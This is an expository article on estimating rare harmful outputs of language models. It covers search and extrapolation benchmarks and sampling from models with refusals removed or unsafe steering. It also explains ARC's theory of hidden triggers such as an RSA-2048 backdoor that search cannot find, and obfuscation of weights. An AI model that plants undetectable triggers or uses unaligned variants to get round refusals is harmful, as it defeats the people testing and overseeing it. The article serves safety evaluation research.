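Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. It measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on each prompt, treats this gap as normally distributed, and calculates the probability that the gap is zero or less. Wu and Hilton used a slightly modified formula with four constants that they fitted to the known probabilities.

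Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the vector of 512 activations from which the model computes its logits. It splits each vector into a component a along one chosen direction and a remainder b, in coordinates where the two are uncorrelated. If a and b are also independent, the a from one prompt can be combined with the b from any other, so n prompts give n² synthetic vectors. With 65,536 prompts, this gives 4.3 billion vectors, and QLD's estimate is the fraction of them that would produce the target.

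QLD can calculate this fraction without testing every pair. For a given b, the values of a that produce the target make up a single interval, so the program sorts the values of a once and uses binary search to count how many fall in each b's interval.

The gain depends on how evenly a and b contribute to the output. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent normal variables. If the target depends on a alone, pairing doesn't help and QLD still needs about 1/p samples. If a and b contribute equally, it needs about 1/√p, or 32,000 for p = 10^-9. If b counts twice as much as a, it needs about p^(-5/9), or 100,000, which is over the budget. Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest vector that produces the target. If the activations were normally distributed, this would be the most likely vector to do so.

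QLD can give a positive estimate even if no search can find a bad prompt, but its accuracy depends on an independence assumption that may be false.

### Results by method and model size

Wu and Hilton measured accuracy with a loss based on the Itakura–Saito divergence. If the true probability is p and the estimate is p̂, the loss is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the methods often gave. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each output x with axᶜ + b before scoring it. They fitted the constants a, b and c to the true probabilities, separately for each method and distribution, and left out the target being scored. For comparison, they also scored the best constant guess, which represents plain sampling. The table shows the average loss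 over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods did better on average than both extrapolation methods at every size. Wu and Hilton also report the squared error of the logarithm, which is easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, it corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 5 for MHIS, 7.5 for ITGIS, 9 for QLD and 14 for the constant guess. The fit reduced these errors, but even the smallest is far larger than the 10% error that Stockmeyer's algorithm can achieve with a perfect oracle.

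ITGIS became less accurate as the models grew, while MHIS did not. Wu and Hilton's explanation is that larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens. The results for individual distributions on the four-layer model vary widely:

| Prompts | Constant | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal characters | 2.48 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
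| Capitalized words from Python code | 2.49 | 2.45 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| Python tokens ending with a colon | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.13 | 1.17 |
| Python tokens starting with "if" | 2.65 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 0.93 |
| "He screamed" or "She screamed", then capitals | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| English words | 2.70 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Spanish tokens | 2.64 | 1.77 | 1.66 | 2.19 |
| Lists such as "A for American R for Return" | 2.50 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 0.55 |

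The last row fits the explanation well. Each list ends with a random letter followed by "for", so the natural next token depends on both that letter and a word earlier in the prompt. Only MHIS can favour such combinations. On the one-layer model, where combinations probably matter less, ITGIS did better on these lists, with a loss of 0.80 against 1.23 for MHIS.

QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish tokens on the one-layer model. More samples improved QLD's estimates only up to a point, and the estimates remained worse than those of the search methods. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption is the main source of error.

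### How much the test shows about search

The two search methods replace the oracle, since they must find bad prompts before they can weight them. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is therefore at least as hard as finding a bad input. If the search finds none, the estimate is zero, which is not an upper bound on p.

The choice of targets made the search easier than it might be in general. An output was included only if random prompts had already produced it at least five times, since four hits in 2^32 runs would put its measured probability below 10^-9. Bad prompts were common enough for brute force to find. The results are little evidence about an output with a probability of 10^-20, for which brute force would need about 23 billion times as many prompts. Gradient-guided search might find its bad prompts just as easily, or it might fail to find them.

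In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on the same benchmark. They found that automatic search often misses every bad prompt if such prompts are rare enough, even when brute force has shown that they exist. The fit in Wu and Hilton's scoring partly hides these failures because it replaces every estimate of zero with the constant b. Parulekar and Liu object that this constant comes from true probabilities, which would not be available for a real model.

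The outputs were also unusually simple. Each was a single token, which anyone worried about it could filter out. The outputs that matter in practice are long texts or sequences of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could detect such an output, for example by checking a program for bugs.

### Why ARC continued with extrapolation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to estimate probabilities from a model's internal structure instead of searching for examples. David Matolcsi, an ARC researcher who contributed to the theory behind the project, considers the paper a negative result for this agenda because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He adds that these were first experiments and are not conclusive.

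ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* mentions more advanced samplers that might have made a stronger baseline than ITGIS and MHIS, but the team did not implement them because it was more interested in extrapolation.

One reason for this interest is that finding a bad input can be infeasible even when its probability is easy to estimate, as with the hash function SHA-256. Another is that a developer could train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. An extrapolation method could provide a training signal even when nobody can find a bad input.

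In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) agreed that search methods were performing best. By then the team was working on theory for much simpler networks with random weights.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied it to neural networks six years before Wu and Hilton's experiment. It needs a score s(x) that is at least zero on bad inputs and otherwise indicates how close an input is to being bad. For an image classifier, the score can be the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right one. In most of their experiments, Webb and colleagues proceeded like this:

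1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and keep the 10% with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first level.
2. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
3. Move each copy up to 1,000 steps by a random walk that rejects any step below the current level.
4. Repeat with a higher level each time until the level reaches zero. Multiply the fractions that survived.

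An event of probability 10^-9 takes nine levels. If the samples at each level were independent, each fraction would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009. The nine variances would add up to 0.0081, giving a relative standard deviation of 9%. The method takes fewer than 10^8 runs of the network, while plain sampling would need about 10^11 for the same accuracy. Because the number of levels grows with the logarithm of 1/p, the method could in principle reach much rarer events.

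The 1986 reduction from sampling to counting also multiplies conditional probabilities, but it assumes a sampler that works at every stage. Multilevel splitting has to produce its own samples with the random walk, and no theorem guarantees that the walk spreads over all the inputs above the current level in the steps available. Webb and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased only with perfect sampling. If some bad inputs are surrounded by inputs with low scores, the survivors may all be elsewhere, and the walk may never reach those bad inputs.

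Webb and colleagues tested 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, and 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10^10 inputs missed eight. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. For each of the other 328 properties, splitting returned zero, which means only that the running estimate had fallen below a chosen threshold. In another experiment this threshold was e^-250, or about 10^-109, which is too small to check by sampling.

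The random walk is harder to run on text because there are no small steps between tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, walks among activation vectors instead of prompts. It scores each vector by how far the target's logit exceeds the others, and it replaces the original distribution with one fitted to ordinary activations. Like QLD, it can give a positive estimate without finding a bad prompt. Its accuracy depends on the fitted distribution, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates for hexadecimal prompts to a poor fit in the tails.

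They scored the methods with a loss that stays finite for an estimate of zero, so they did not need Wu and Hilton's transformation. When errors in both directions counted about equally, GA-AMLS beat QLD, ITGIS and MHIS on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD was therefore the best earlier method on the two-layer model, although ITGIS and MHIS had both beaten it there in Wu and Hilton's results. The negative result for extrapolation seems to depend partly on how one treats a search that finds nothing. When underestimates counted much more than overestimates, QLD beat GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

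### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

Five methods from 2026 fix the prompt and take their randomness from the model's sampling of each response token. The random bits used in sampling then serve as the input. This has the practical advantage that the model can continue any partial response exactly as it normally would.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) uses this for a form of splitting that needs no random walk. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the partial responses, using the model's internal activations to predict how each will turn out. Suppose there are 100 partial responses with a weight of 0.01 each, and only two look likely to turn out badly. The method can continue 50 copies drawn from those two, each with weight 0.0004, and 50 drawn from the other 98, each with weight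 0.0196. If three of the first 50 turn out badly and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a bad response is 3 × 0.0004 = 0.0012.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the groups are formed. Poor groups make it less reliable, though, and an unbiased estimate can still be zero on almost every run, as happens with plain sampling of rare outputs.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues sample whole responses with a random walk. Each step cuts the current text at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result to favour extreme values of some score. As in MHIS, the biased distributions have unknown normalizing constants. Dorman and colleagues run the walk at several strengths of bias and solve for all the constants together.

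Dorman and colleagues tested this on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens each, the walk reached probability densities several orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling did. Doubling the length of the walks changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full value, so they regard these estimates as probably correct only to the order of magnitude. Some of the least readable stories were one syllable repeated dozens of times.

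In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling with a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They create this version by taking the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding it while the model generates a response. This makes harmful responses more common, and the importance weights correct for the change. To keep these weights from varying too much, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

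Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but with random sampling it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts. Importance sampling matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and needed 500 to estimate probabilities of about 10^-4. The comparison cannot test probabilities much lower than that, because they had only 10,000 plain samples per request and left out requests for which none of the samples was harmful.

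*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as 10^-9 and has independent estimates of the true values for comparison. The method trains the unsafe version of the model by changing the model's weights. Training optimizes a smooth substitute for the event, so it needs no examples of the event itself, and the updates become more conservative when the importance weights grow uneven.

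Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In one group of events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. For events below 10^-7 on the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. They also tried the random walk of Dorman and colleagues, which found no hits for events with known probabilities below about 10^-5. Their explanation is that small changes to a text rarely lead to isolated groups of bad outputs.

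Pernice and Aranguri estimate the probability of a harmful answer without needing one from the original model. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose tendency to refuse harmful requests has been removed. A parameter α sets the blend, with α = 0 for the modified version and α = 1 for the original. As α rises, the logarithm of the frequency of harmful answers falls roughly along a straight line. If the blended model complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, extrapolating the line gives a frequency of 10^-5 at α = 1.

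The test was to identify, among harmful requests that Qwen had refused 100 times in a row, those it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. This measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate its probabilities are. Pernice and Aranguri say the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

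All five methods estimate the probability for one exact prompt, which can be a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request, their estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10^-12 with the original wording and 1.5 × 10^-3, or about one harmful answer in 700, with one of the rewrites. They could not check the smaller figure by plain sampling.

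## SHA-256 and hidden triggers: inputs that no known search finds

SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic hash function that scrambles an input of any length into 256 bits. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask how likely it is that some 256-bit input hashes to all zeros. With one query, an NP oracle would settle whether such an input exists, but no known search can do so in practice. Trial and error would take about 2^256 hashes, or 10^77.

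Christiano and colleagues estimate the answer by following the bits through the SHA-256 circuit and treating the inputs of each operation as independent. Almost every intermediate bit then has an even chance of being 0 or 1, and so does every output bit. If the output bits are also independent, each input gives all zeros with probability 2^-256. If different inputs behave independently as well, the probability that at least one of them does so is

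1 − (1 − 2^-256)^(2^256) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

### Good estimates without a single bad input

The argument does not replace the oracle for this particular output. If K inputs give all zeros, then p = K/2^256, and under the independence assumption K is 0 with probability 37%, 1 with probability 37%, and larger otherwise. The natural estimate, 2^-256, is exactly right if K = 1, but no positive estimate has a small relative error if K = 0.

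The same reasoning does much better on outputs that are a little less rare. Suppose an input is bad when its hash begins with a given number of zeros:

| Leading zeros | Estimate of p | Expected number of bad inputs | Relative standard deviation | Hashes needed to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.1 × 10^-13 | 2^216 | 3 × 10^-33 | 2^40 |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10^-31 | 2^156 | 3 × 10^-24 | 2^100 |
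| 256 | 8.6 × 10^-78 | 1 | 100% | 2^256 |

With 100 zeros, a machine computing a trillion hashes a second would need about 40 billion years to find a bad input. Yet if SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the estimate of p is correct to 23 decimal places. Stockmeyer's algorithm would need about 10^23 copies of the formula to be as precise.

The condition matters more than the exact figures, because the standard deviations in the table measure only the error that chance can cause. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this error from the possibility that someone later notices a connection that the argument left out. For example, 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1, because one of x and x + 1 is always even. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent ignores this connection and suggests that infinitely many such pairs exist. The standard deviations would be meaningless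 if SHA-256 had a hidden regularity of this kind.

### One-way functions and the RSA-2048 trigger

A function g is one-way if a polynomial-time program can compute it but no efficient program can invert it. This means that any efficient randomized algorithm given g(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance, smaller than one over any polynomial in the input length, of finding an input that g maps to that value. The definition does not strictly apply to SHA-256, which has a fixed output size, but SHA-256 is designed to be similarly hard to invert.

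An NP oracle can invert any such g bit by bit. So if one-way functions exist, P ≠ NP and no efficient program can replace the oracle. P ≠ NP alone leaves open the possibility that solvers fail only on formulas that nobody encounters in practice. One-way functions would rule that out, because anyone could produce hard formulas by picking x and publishing g(x).

One possible hidden trigger is the pair of large primes whose product is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* mentions a model that acts catastrophically when it encounters these factors. Such a model would only have to multiply two numbers in the prompt and compare the result with a stored copy of RSA-2048. Every wrong pair produces the same harmless output, so a search can't use the model's behaviour to get closer to the factors.

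Stockmeyer's theorem still applies. Let the random bits encode two 1,024-bit numbers, and suppose both prime factors have that length. Then exactly two inputs are bad, one for each order of the factors, so p = 2^-2047. A search with an NP oracle would find one of them in about two thousand queries.

We know this value of p without factoring the number because we know how it was made. A computer can quickly test whether an arbitrary number of the same size is prime, but no fast method is known for counting its prime factors.

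A probability of 2^-2047 is also not very reassuring if someone who knows the factors can enter them. ARC therefore wants the distribution D to include inputs that nobody can currently sample, such as "the factors of RSA-2048". An estimator that accounted for the model's comparison could determine, without factoring the number, that the bad output is certain under this D.

Nobody has proved that SHA-256 or multiplication is hard to invert, and a large enough quantum computer could factor RSA-2048. Either example could fail if people or AI systems found a new attack. The general argument would still hold as long as some one-way function exists.

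### Why estimation can be as hard as search

Estimation does not escape the limits on search in general, though the SHA-256 table might suggest that it does. One can build a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. Such a generator is a program G that expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose G turns 128 bits into 256. Fix a string y, and let f(s) = 1 when G(s) = y.

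If y came from G, at least one seed is bad. If y is truly random, the probability that any seed is bad is at most 2^128/2^256 = 2^-128. An estimate with any finite relative error would be positive in the first case and almost certainly zero in the second, so it would distinguish the two. Therefore no efficient program can make such estimates reliably, even on average over y. Studying the code of f does not help, because the code differs between the two cases only in y.

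In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered a similar case, in which a function on N inputs is equally likely to have one bad input or none, and it is computationally hard to tell which. ARC considers 1/(2N) a reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input is bad. This is half the true probability if the bad input exists. If it doesn't, the true probability is zero and the relative error is infinite. Such an estimate can be right on average over functions while failing the relative-error standard on every one of them.

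### Deducing a probability from structure

In one of ARC's examples of estimating p without finding a bad input, a checker reports a bad output only when three conditions all hold, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, then p = 10^-18. Measuring how often each condition holds takes about 3 × 10^8 runs in total to estimate p to within about 10%, while plain sampling would need 10^20.

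It is hard to know when independence fails. For a formula with C clauses of three variables each, treating the clauses as independent gives a satisfaction probability of (7/8)^C. For the three-clause formula with 20 satisfying assignments out of 32, this estimate is 67%, while the true value is 62.5%. A single shared variable can cause a much larger error. If x appears without "not" in 20 clauses that otherwise share no variables, the estimate for those clauses is 7%, but the true value is just over 50% because all 20 hold whenever x is true.

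Neural networks can contain such hidden connections between layers. In an example from ARC, one layer computes a complicated bit h(x) and passes it on along with x. The next layer computes h(x) again and checks whether the two values agree. The values always agree, but a method that summarizes one layer at a time treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. A better estimator would have to account for the fact that the two layers perform the same computation.

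### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle proposes that a short explanation can always supply such knowledge. It concerns a network M with weights θ, which takes a context c and an input x and outputs a number. The task is to estimate the average output over random x for a given c. In ARC's main version, every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

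- G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(1/ε²) times the running time of M.
- Its squared error, averaged over random c, is at most ε² times the variance of M's output over random x, also averaged over c.
- G is mechanistic.

Plain sampling with 1/ε² inputs takes the same amount of computation and has the same expected squared error. The context prevents a trivial solution in which π states the answer, because a short π can't hold the answers for every context.

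"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. Roughly, G must deduce its estimate from the structure of M and may not assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose π suggests an average output of 0, and G then checks 100 n-bit inputs and finds that M outputs 1 on all of them. A sampler would estimate 1, but G should return 100/2^n.

The principle is a weak requirement for rare outputs. If p is 10^-12 in every context and the budget is 10^6 samples, then ε² is 10^-6 and the variance of a 0-or-1 output, p(1 − p), is about 10^-12. The permitted squared error is therefore about 10^-18, and the permitted error is about 10^-9. The answer 0 is off by 10^-12, a thousandth of the permitted error, so it passes, as does any other answer up to about 10^-9. In general, 0 is good enough whenever p is below about 1/N for a budget of N samples. So an estimator can match sampling perfectly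 and still be unable to distinguish 10^-12 from 10^-15.

ARC regards matching sampling as the most one can prove for every network, but expects to do much better on trained ones. It gives an example of a network where large gains are impossible. The output depends on only ten input bits, and its 1,024 values are effectively random. A mechanistic estimator with time to check 512 of them would assume that half of the rest are ones, and its typical error would be half that of 512 random samples. A trained network has more structure, and ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling in every case would use that structure to beat sampling by a wide margin. That would help with rare outputs, but it does not follow from the principle, because an estimator can satisfy the principle's error bound while ignoring rare outputs.

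### Random networks

The best evidence for ARC's hope comes from networks with random weights, which need no explanation because they have no learned structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with normally distributed inputs. Its algorithm tracks cumulants, which are statistics that start with the mean and covariance and go on to measure how far a distribution is from normal. It computes the cumulants of each layer's activations from the previous layer's, dropping the higher-order ones, without running the network on any input.

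Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of width n and a fixed number of layers, the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of order n at the same accuracy. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small error tolerances. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, which Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to a lack of hardware optimization.

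Wu and colleagues also tested rare outputs by estimating how often a value in the last layer exceeds a threshold. Using as much compute as 5,695 samples, their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 2 × 10^-6, which is 100 times lower than one over the number of samples. Sampling would need about six million runs for the same accuracy. The algorithm remained better than every baseline down to nearly 10^-8. An estimate of zero would have met the matching standard, so these results go well beyond it.

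The Alignment Research Center has similar methods for other random problems. According to its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, they roughly match or beat sampling on random formulas with three variables per clause, but are further behind on permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones. The standard can again be easy to meet for formulas. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the average satisfaction probability is about 6 × 10^-24, so an estimate of zero would pass at any feasible compute budget.

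The cumulant method's assumption that low-order cumulants matter most can fail in a trained network, where a few specific high-order cumulants may matter more than all the low-order ones. The algorithm has no way to determine which to keep. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem, along with very deep and very narrow random ones. Methods that extrapolate from activations had already performed worse than gradient-guided search on small trained transformers.

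### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its belief that good explanations exist on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which send different inputs to different outputs.

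Let C be a reversible circuit from 3n bits to 3n bits. The property P(C) holds if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- For every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

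If C were a random permutation, P would be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^-n. About 2^n inputs should violate P, and the probability that none does is roughly e^(−2^n). For n = 20, this is about 10^-455,391. ARC suggests building random circuits from n² layers of random three-bit gates, and for n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits. If each behaved like an independent random permutation, the chance that any of them had the property would be negligible. Circuits that do have it, such as the one that flips every bit, should have some structure that explains why.

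An NP oracle decides P(C) in one query. Whether some input ending in n zeros has an output that also ends in n zeros is an NP question, and P(C) holds exactly when the answer is no. With the oracle, V could ignore the advice. The conjecture is about how much a short, checkable advice string can help V without the oracle.

If V had to reject every circuit that violates P, instead of only 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. ARC shows this by turning any Boolean function F on n bits into a reversible circuit. On an input made of three n-bit blocks x, y and z, the circuit changes nothing if F(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if F(x) = 0. An input with z = 0 is then a counterexample to P exactly when F(x) = 1, so P holds exactly when F is unsatisfiable.

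The 99% makes V easier to construct, but it also makes V's acceptance weaker evidence. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only one violation is expected, so the property holds with probability about 1/e, for the same reason that SHA-256 may have no input that gives all zeros. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, and the only available explanation seems to be that the first n bits are untouched. That is also true of the circuits that lack the property, so V would accept many of those too. An accepted explanation therefore shows only that P would not be an outrageous coincidence, not that the circuit has no bad inputs.

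In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers said they believe NP ≠ coNP. They also said that many theoretical computer scientists think their conjecture is false. One commenter argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. The researchers replied that isolated coincidences should be expected among many statements, and only an excess of them needs an explanation. They also sampled small circuits that satisfy P and found the cause obvious in each, though this may not hold for large circuits.

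*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version for neural networks. It uses random networks whose activation functions average to zero, which makes their outputs nearly independent.

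### Obfuscation and the case for watching training

Even if a good explanation exists, finding it in a finished network may be infeasible. Anyone who reads the code of the RSA-2048 model can at least see the multiplication and the comparison. But most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled using a method called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which one a scrambled version came from. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that analysing a network whose weights were scrambled this way would be hopeless in the worst case.

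ARC replies that one must watch the training process and record each structure as it enters the weights. The matching sampling principle has a second version for this purpose. A training algorithm T turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm E uses the same seed to produce the explanation, taking at most a constant factor longer than T. ARC argues that because the training process selected the weights, a process with similar resources must be able to determine how it selected them. If E took as long as T, running both would take twice as much computation as training alone.

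In the pseudorandom example, if the training program drew a seed s and stored y = G(s) in the model, E would have access to s, which shows that a bad input exists. If y arrived in the training data, E would have access only to y. E would still meet ARC's standard, because it would have at least as much information as the model, but an attacker who had planted y could still know the trigger.

ARC does not require the estimator to verify the explanation. A training program might try many random settings and keep one with an unusually high rate of bad outputs. E could report this, but might have no short proof of it. ARC estimates that requiring verifiable explanations would increase the running time by a factor of the length of θ, which it considers impractical for real networks. The no-coincidence conjecture, by contrast, is about advice that V can check in polynomial time.

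The explanation must also cover the trigger. A comment in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes an algorithm that builds the explanation piece by piece within a compute budget, guided by a measure of each piece's importance. If that measure reflects average behaviour, it assigns almost no importance to a trigger that never fires in training. ARC noted in 2024 that a feature could be crucial for predicting catastrophes but nearly useless for modelling typical inputs, and left the choice of a better measure open.

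ARC's current best guess is that an explanation should be a compressed description of a network's weights, presenting them as a random draw from a more structured distribution. ARC notes that one-way functions complicate this too, because if a network begins by applying one to its own weights, the useful description may be of the result rather than the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which structure must be identified and passed to an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".
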